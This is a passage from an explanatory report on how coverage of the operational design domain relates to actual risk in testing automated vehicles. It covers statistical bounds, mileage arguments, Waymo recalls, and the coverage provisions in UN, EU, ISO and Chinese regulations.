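The untested cell accounts for about 99% of the risk. If the vehicle failed there only as often as elsewhere, the overall rate would be 0.1 failures per million scenarios instead of 10.1, and coverage would still be 99%. Two vehicles with the same coverage can therefore differ a hundredfold in risk.

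Testing the last untested cell would bring coverage to 100%, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the risk would still be unknown. Coverage measures the share of cells tested, not how often the vehicle would fail in them.

Exposure is also hard to measure. An ODD lists the conditions a vehicle may meet but not how often it meets them, and roadworks and new roads keep changing those frequencies. Estimates are least precise for rare situations. A developer who has recorded a situation three times in a million scenarios can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs between 0.6 and 8.8 times per million.

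### What a passed test proves

If a vehicle fails in a cell with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests there is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in the cell, with no failures | The failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
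| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A single pass is enough to cover a cell, but it is very weak evidence that failures there are rare. To demonstrate the failure probability of one in ten million from the first example, the developer would need 30 million passes in each of the 99 cells, or almost 3 billion tests in total.

Passes in different cells can be combined to bound the vehicle's overall failure probability. If 100 cells are equally common in traffic and the vehicle passes one test in each, that probability is at most about 3%, the same bound as for 100 passes in one cell. But if one of the cells makes up half of all driving, the vehicle can pass a test in every cell and still fail in almost half of the scenarios it encounters.

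These bounds hold only if the tests are drawn at random from the cell, in the proportions that real traffic produces. Running a cut-in with a 14 m gap 300 times shows little about a cut-in with a 6 m gap. The pass or fail verdicts must also be right, which simulators can't guarantee, and the passes apply only to the software version tested.

Testers usually hope to run far fewer tests by assuming that a vehicle that passes one test would also pass similar or easier ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) split this into two assumptions. The first, which they call rationality, is that a vehicle that passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones. For example, if it copes with a van cutting in 10 m ahead, it should cope with one cutting in 20 m ahead. The second, determinacy, is that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre from one starting state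 will also complete it from every state it passed through on the way. If it can overtake a cyclist starting from 40 m behind, it should also succeed when the test starts halfway through that approach.

Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested didn't satisfy these properties. A planner chooses between ways of handling a situation, and more room can lead it to a worse choice. It might brake and wait when a gap is short, but try to go first when the gap is slightly longer and not get through in time. Testing only the hardest case in a cell, the short gap, would then miss the failure.

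Li and colleagues also warn that some passed tests are worthless as evidence. For example, if a car reaches a green light at a speed that takes it through without any adjustment, the tester can't tell whether it was driving carefully or recklessly.

They conclude that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible and that developers should design autopilots to have both properties. The first conclusion may be too pessimistic for commercial systems, which could be more consistent than the open ones. The bound from random passes also needs neither property, but it requires 300 tests in each cell to get down to 1%, so a list of 1,000 cells would take 300,000 tests.

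### Counting miles instead of cells

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the same formula to road miles. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

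That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on injury rate.

Fleets have grown since then. A fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly the number Waymo recalled in December 2025, would take five months to drive the 275 million miles. But the developer would probably update the software several times in that period, so the miles would be evidence about several different systems.

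A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation is based only on a car's mileage. Developers would already have taken many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their vehicle's death rate is half that of human drivers and a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% confident in the lower rate.

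Coverage could help support the initial 90%, but someone would have to work out how much confidence a given coverage percentage justifies. Zhao and colleagues describe finding such starting figures for autonomous vehicles as an open problem.

They also compare how well the two kinds of testing find faults, citing a study by Adams of large IBM software systems. In that study, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of normal use on average. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent only a tenth as many failures as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A test suite that covers every unusual situation may find many faults that rarely cause failures.

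An example of their model has 1,000 tests, 100 cells and a single fault that makes the vehicle fail in 1% of the scenarios in one cell. Scenario testing runs ten tests in every cell, while ordinary driving tests each cell as often as its scenarios occur.

| Exposure of the faulty cell | Failures the fault causes per million scenarios | Chance that ten tests per cell find it | Chance that 1,000 ordinary scenarios find it |
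|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10% | 86% |

Testing all cells evenly is better than ordinary driving at finding faults in cells that make up less than 1% of driving, but worse at finding faults in more common cells. This result comes from a simple model, which assumes that there is only one fault and that repairing it always works and breaks nothing else.

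Testers can also use scenario tests to estimate risk. They can run extra tests in dangerous cells, estimate the failure probability in each cell, multiply it by the cell's exposure, and add the results. This calculation doesn't use the coverage percentage, but it omits the risk from any cell without tests.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking first that simulated and real failure rates agree within a set tolerance, because most of the tests would run in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios. An improved simulator passes the check with a tolerance of two percentage points, and 50,000 simulated scenarios then put the real rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range, from 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulator would have to match the road much more closely for the extra runs to improve the estimate.

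### Estimating what the list leaves out

The risk formula works only if the list includes every situation. Nobody can assign an exposure to a situation they haven't thought of, but statisticians can estimate how common the missing situations are as a group.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like asking how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete the album. They count how often each known type of scenario appears in recorded driving, then add one imaginary unseen type with a frequency they choose. A computer then repeatedly draws scenarios at random to find how many draws it takes for every type to appear.

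In one example with invented frequencies, a developer has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios containing 45 types. If a 46th type had a frequency of one in 10,000, the developer would need 46,561 scenarios for a 99% chance of seeing all 46 types. The developer already has enough scenarios to stop looking for types this common. If the 46th type had a frequency of one in 100,000, the same chance would require 512,982 scenarios.

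The number of known types has little effect on the answer, because the rarest type almost always takes longest to appear. The formula for passed tests therefore gives a close approximation, about 46,050 scenarios for the first case.

The calculation shows that if such a type existed, the recordings would very probably have included it. The probability that one exists also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, so Hauer and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that there is a 99% probability that none exists.

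A scenario type just below the one-in-10,000 limit can still matter a great deal. If the vehicle fails in a tenth of such scenarios, they add about ten failures per million, as many as the untested cell in the first example. Where the recordings are made also matters. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains.

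Good–Turing estimation, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids having to guess how rare the missing type is:

share of driving made up of unseen types ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (scenarios recorded)

If 20 types appear exactly once in 50,000 scenarios, unseen types make up about 0.04% of driving, and the next new one should turn up after about 2,500 more scenarios. The estimate uses types seen only once because, when there are many of them, there are probably other rare types that happened not to appear.

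The Good–Turing estimate of how often unseen types of situation occur depends on how finely the types are divided. De Gelder and colleagues sorted German motorway recordings into ten categories with 18 tags, and the rarest of the 180 combinations appeared 12 times. Because no combination appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero. But the recordings came from six locations and tracked only cars and trucks. The estimate would be above zero if a finer division left some type with a single appearance, or if one motorcycle had been tracked and counted as a new type.

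De Gelder and colleagues also distinguish coverage from completeness, meaning whether the driving data contain all the relevant details. If the recordings left out some vehicles' movements, coverage could still be high because the remaining vehicles might fill every category. They leave measuring completeness to future work but describe some earlier related measures. One is a count of the different sequences of manoeuvres in the data, although nobody knows how many exist in total. Another uses the recordings to estimate a probability curve for each parameter, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, and calculates the expected error in the curve. The error shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero. It is also an average over the whole curve, so it can be small even if the recordings include hardly any emergency stops.

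### Many rare surprises

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that most of the danger may lie in situations that are each too rare to appear in testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and their developers fix every problem they see.

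| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| After the fixes, a surprise occurs | Almost never | Every 1.01 million miles |

The same testing eliminates almost all surprises for the first vehicle but practically none for the second. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if the surprises have this "heavy tail". The vehicle also needs to recognize unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

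Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and the two vehicles are hypothetical. A developer could check which one its vehicle resembles by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs. The first vehicle would meet the same surprises again and again. The second would meet about 990 kinds once and only about five kinds twice. Good–Turing estimation would then predict 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is the rate that remains after the fixes. This check would work only if engineers agreed on when two surprises are of the same kind.

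Surprises can arise from ordinary situations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. For the pedestrian, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. For the worker, it should wait until the sign is turned round. A test suite with full pairwise coverage could include pedestrians with stop signs without ever distinguishing these two cases.

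Koopman thinks developers need to find only enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants, people who respond to a vehicle's requests for help when its software is uncertain. This works only if the software detects when it needs help, and if the assistant understands the scene and gives the right answer in time.

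The argument is weaker where Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and says that every mistake not caused by an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. By that reasoning, a vehicle with working equipment could never mishandle a situation its developers had prepared it for, yet Waymo's cars seem to have done so with school buses.

### School buses and a flooded road

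In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for such a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo describes the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

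The software had an older feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car. The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

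Waymo had therefore prepared for stopped school buses. The cars recognised the buses and had started to respond correctly. But the report doesn't describe what Waymo tested before the August release. Waymo may not have tested a car that waits for a bus while its software treats the car as blocking the bus. It may also have tested that combination only with older software, or too few times to see a failure. A list with one item for "stopped school bus" would have shown full coverage in all three cases.

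The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a case of the same problem after the recall in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

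The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car clearly detected the bus. A remote assistant gave the wrong answer, so a test suite that covered only the software could have included this scene and passed. To reproduce the failure, testers would have to include remote assistants and their mistakes.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo's report says the update went out "following successful validation", so the company already knew about the situation and had tested its solution. A passed validation, like a covered cell, can therefore leave failures that appear only after many more encounters. The update may still have lowered the rate of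 violations. It had been in place for almost a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, and nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many school buses the cars met in each period.

Another Waymo recall involves much rarer conditions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a higher-speed road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. Because the software could already detect flooding, this too was a known hazard that the car mishandled. The failure depended on the type of road as well as the water, so testers who tried a flooded lane only on a slow city street could have marked "flooded lane" as covered without finding the failure. The defect description doesn't show whether Waymo had also tested flooding at higher speeds.

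## How much coverage do regulators require and companies demonstrate?

UN Regulation No. 185 will be the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems. It requires "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain (ODD) but sets no minimum percentage. Each manufacturer decides how to measure coverage and how much is enough, and an approval authority judges whether the manufacturer's reasons are good.

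The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the regulation in June 2026. In March, Japan's representative had explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to meeting records on *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the regulation, it must show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

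### What manufacturers must show

Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant provisions in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those where the ADS must start a fallback response |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer explains how its scenarios reasonably cover the ODD and its boundaries, and gives its method, metrics and targets |
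| 8.3.1.4(g) | The test evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions and events, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessors check that simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessors check whether the tests are suitable, particularly their coverage, consistency and relevance |

A manufacturer therefore can't just report a large number of simulations. It has to choose a metric, set a target and defend both.

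Foretellix claims more than the provisions it quotes support. It tells developers that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but none of those provisions excludes them, and road testing is one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors combine. Foretellix also calls this the first regulation to make manufacturers prove ODD coverage, although EU rules have required "sufficient test coverage" since 2022. The company would benefit if manufacturers thought they needed new coverage tools.

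Annex 7 defines coverage as the degree to which the scenarios include enough driving situations to validate the requirements. Manufacturers can measure it on the scenarios they feed into the tests and on what the ADS demonstrates in them. For example, if a developer runs 50 tests in which the car comes up behind a cyclist and the car overtakes in only two, all 50 count towards coverage of the input scenarios, but only two show how it overtakes. The driving networks that Saha and colleagues tested never overtook in the opposite lane, so measuring only the input scenarios would have counted this manoeuvre as tested when it never happened.

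A single coverage figure for all three kinds of testing can also hide weak evidence. Suppose an ODD has 100 cells, simulation covers 95 of them, and track and road tests together cover 50 of the same 95. Combined coverage is 95%, but for 45 cells the only evidence comes from simulation. An assessor would learn more from a separate figure for each kind of test.

Even the definition of a road user can change the list. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), an expert from Sentient Futures proposed in May that the definition should include animals. Others pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further. A manufacturer that counts coverage by type of road user would need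 to know whether animals are included.

### When the regulation takes effect

News reports from June disagree about when the regulation enters into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of roughly one month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July supports the January date. Countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from the notice to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. In December 2026 it is still legally a draft, despite the June vote. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it.

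Members of the 1958 agreement, who include the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26, under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech describes the GTR as a non-binding template that each country can choose to turn into law.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. In July, NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and verification and validation methods among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until July 2027, so American developers won't have final federal guidance on coverage soon.

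### How assessors might judge "reasonable" coverage

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the regulation. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed wording for the paragraph on combined coverage, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. Under the proposal, assessors can evaluate coverage using four items and the ways in which they depend on one another:

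- the operational environment, such as road types and weather
- behavioural competencies, meaning what the ADS must be able to do, such as changing lanes
- types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

A footnote adds that no single item can robustly document coverage on its own. This is sensible, since a suite might include every kind of weather without ever requiring the car to give way. But a separate coverage percentage for each of the four items wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a manufacturer lists 10 environments, 8 competencies, 12 scenario types and 20 rules. If each test covers one entry from each list, 20 tests could reach 100% on all four lists but would cover at most 120 of the 896 possible pairs of entries from different lists, or 13%. The Commission's reference to how the items depend on one another suggests that assessors should look for this kind of gap.

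None of the four items concerns activity inside a neural network, so a manufacturer could document coverage under this proposal without calculating neuron coverage or surprise coverage. That is reasonable, given how poorly neuron coverage has predicted faults. The issue may return, though, because Japan proposed in October that the UN group consider whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements. In its proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, Japan mentions how little anyone can see of such a model's decision-making.

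The guidance isn't final. The UN's working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to the forum's November session, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. If both timetables hold, authorities will have the regulation more than a month before they have agreed guidance on it.

Some of the regulation's wording may change too. Sections 6 and 7 contain the requirements, and section 8 covers how authorities assess them. In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, or merge it into the others. Three of the five coverage provisions in the table are in section 8, including the one on combined coverage.

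### The European Union's rules

The EU adopted its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, four years before the UN vote. Its wording on coverage is similar to the UN's. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) reproduce the relevant passages and explain how authorities should read them. Their guidance, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, is not binding.

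The selected tests must provide "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences. Authorities also check whether the manufacturer's validation plans are robust enough, for example whether they provide reasonable coverage of the chosen scenarios. An authority may use "minimum coverage thresholds" when it assesses the results, but the regulation gives no values for them.

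A manufacturer can leave conditions untested if it convinces the authority that the vehicle would still be safely under control in them. Some untested conditions are unavoidable in a large ODD, so the quality of the argument about them can matter as much as the coverage figure.

The authority also has to conduct or witness some physical tests, and it can't approve a vehicle on simulations alone. The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, and the authority drops any that fall outside the vehicle's ODD. Ciuffo and colleagues let the authority decide how much to test, so one authority might repeat far more of a manufacturer's tests than another.

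Such spot checks are useful only if there are enough of them. If a vehicle would fail in 5% of the cells that its manufacturer reported as passed, ten randomly chosen checks have a 40% chance of finding at least one failure, and fifty have a 92% chance.

### Who writes the list

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, give more detail on how to choose scenarios. They suggest listing "descriptors" of the ODD and possible hazards, such as road features and the actions of other road users, and combining these into scenarios. Engineers can compare the result with accident reports and recorded drives. If a real accident involves something that no descriptor can express, they add a new one, which produces new combinations.

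The manufacturer supplies the list of descriptors used to indicate coverage, so it chooses both the tests and the list against which their coverage is measured. The 2024 guidance also provides no method for turning the generated scenarios into a catalogue of concrete tests.

The guidance does offer a good safeguard against convenient omissions. Every scenario the process generates should go into the later risk analysis, even if engineers then label it "implausible" or its consequences "not serious". The written record lets an assessor challenge exclusions that might go unnoticed if someone deleted the scenarios before the analysis.

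Both the UN and EU rules limit the list to what is "reasonably foreseeable". Ciuffo and colleagues treat foreseeability as a matter of degree. In their example, braking by other vehicles ranges from normal braking, through sudden braking that is unreasonable but fairly likely, to the extremely unlikely case of a driver cutting in and braking fully on a clear high-speed road. Two manufacturers could set different limits on what counts as foreseeable braking and both report full coverage of it.

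Some unforeseen situations can appear only after approval. EU manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and send the authority a yearly report on how the vehicles have performed. The 2024 guidance recommends that each immediate notification include details such as the location, the injuries and the automated systems active at the time. It doesn't mention including whether the manufacturer had already tested the situation in which the event occurred. With that information, authorities could start to compare incidents in covered and uncovered situations.

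### A number for risk instead of coverage

A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative risk limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The footnote gives manufacturers a target, but they would struggle to show that they meet it. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 3,000 cars driving continuously for nearly 14 months, and no coverage percentage can replace that evidence.

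The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on how many vehicles manufacturers could get approved. Mistakes in judging coverage are more serious in larger fleets because more vehicles can encounter the same untested situation.

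### International, American and Chinese standards

Manufacturers can also follow technical standards, which mostly describe how to build the argument for safety.

| Document | What it covers | Minimum coverage percentage |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of ADS, using the manufacturer's own metrics and targets | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles, with optional coverage thresholds | None |
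| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise even when no component has broken, such as a sensor that sees poorly in fog | None |
| ISO 34505 | Evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases | None |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case for an autonomous product should address | None |
| GB 44721:2026 (China) | Vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems | None given in GlobalAutoRegs' summary |

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, but developers set their own targets. UL 4600, an American standard, similarly leaves pass/fail criteria to the developer and its assessors. It is most useful as a long list of things that developers might have left out of a safety case.

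China's standard is mandatory and may be more specific. The government published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs summarises detailed rules on how a vehicle must stop when it can't continue safely, for example by switching on its hazard lights and trying to reach the roadside. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules would follow the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. Such detail makes individual tests easier to judge, but it doesn't specify how many situations to test.

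Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for more. It requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of an AI component's ODD, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center explain. They add that existing methods scale poorly when the ODD has many parameters. Even a small test suite could meet the requirement if the developer divided up the ODD coarsely enough, so it may not be much stricter in practice than "reasonable coverage".

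### What companies publish

Developers have published more about their methods than about their results. Nuro's researchers have described how to label recorded drives automatically and how to create artificial scenes that fill gaps in coverage. Those papers explain how a company might find what it hasn't tested, but they don't show how much of a robotaxi's ODD its tests have covered.

Waabi's researchers published a figure of 94% for their GUARD method, but it applied to a single motion planner in simulation. Advertising such a figure without mentioning the failures that GUARD missed would be very misleading.

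Waymo has published how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It separates hazards in the vehicle's design, in its driving behaviour and in the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria based on measures of safety performance. This is closer to what the public needs to know than a coverage percentage, but an outsider would also need the test results to check whether Waymo had met its criteria.

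Song and colleagues found that even the companies' own testing experts have trouble judging whether their evidence is good enough. An approval authority that sees only a selection of that evidence will probably have trouble judging it too.

### Should regulators set a minimum percentage?

A fixed minimum would be easy to check and would give every manufacturer the same target, but it would also reward them for raising the percentage in the easiest way. Suppose a regulator required 95% coverage and a developer had tested 800 of the 1,000 cells in its ODD. The 200 untested cells all involve snow or heavy rain at night.

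| What the developer does | New calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the 150 easiest of the remaining cells | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Merges each untested cell with a different tested one | 800 / 800 | 100% |
| Removes 160 of the untested cells from the ODD | 800 / 840 | 95% |

Testing the easiest cells provides new evidence but leaves the 50 hardest untested. Merging cells produces the highest figure but no new evidence. Removing cells from the ODD makes the vehicle less useful, but could make it much safer if it reliably stays out of the excluded conditions. All three would satisfy a rule based only on the percentage.

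However, a developer that sets its own target can do the same things and also lower the target. The example is therefore a weak argument for letting manufacturers choose their own percentage, though it is a good argument against relying on one. A better argument for flexibility is that a slow shuttle on a single route and a robotaxi in a large city need different lists, and a single minimum could be excessive for the shuttle and far too low for the robotaxi. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft GTR's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

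The main drawback of flexibility is that approvals are hard to compare when manufacturers use different metrics and lists. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so if one authority accepts weak coverage arguments, vehicles it approves can enter markets whose own authorities would have rejected them.

Regulators could require a minimum list of scenarios instead of a coverage percentage, as the EU has partly done. Every vehicle would then face certain tests, but manufacturers know what those tests are and can prepare for them. The French transport directorate DGITM (2023) also notes that testing on a short list of important scenarios assesses how the vehicle responds regardless of how often each scenario occurs, and that it isn't obvious how to reconcile this with an estimate of risk across all events.

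The UN rules also let assessors choose their own confirmatory tests. The Commission's proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), allows them to base these tests on the ADS's description, its ODD and the claims in its safety case, and to run some in simulation. If assessors keep their choices secret until the tests begin, manufacturers will find it harder to prepare only for the easy cells. But an assessor who selects only from the manufacturer's scenarios will miss whatever the manufacturer left out.

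Regulators have begun work that could make approvals easier to compare. A UN workshop where authorities and manufacturers can share interpretations of the rules as they put them into practice first met in October 2026. A task force on exchanging information about scenarios has its first meeting on 17 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the task force's work leads to a shared list of scenarios, authorities could measure every manufacturer's tests against the same situations, even without agreeing on a minimum coverage percentage.
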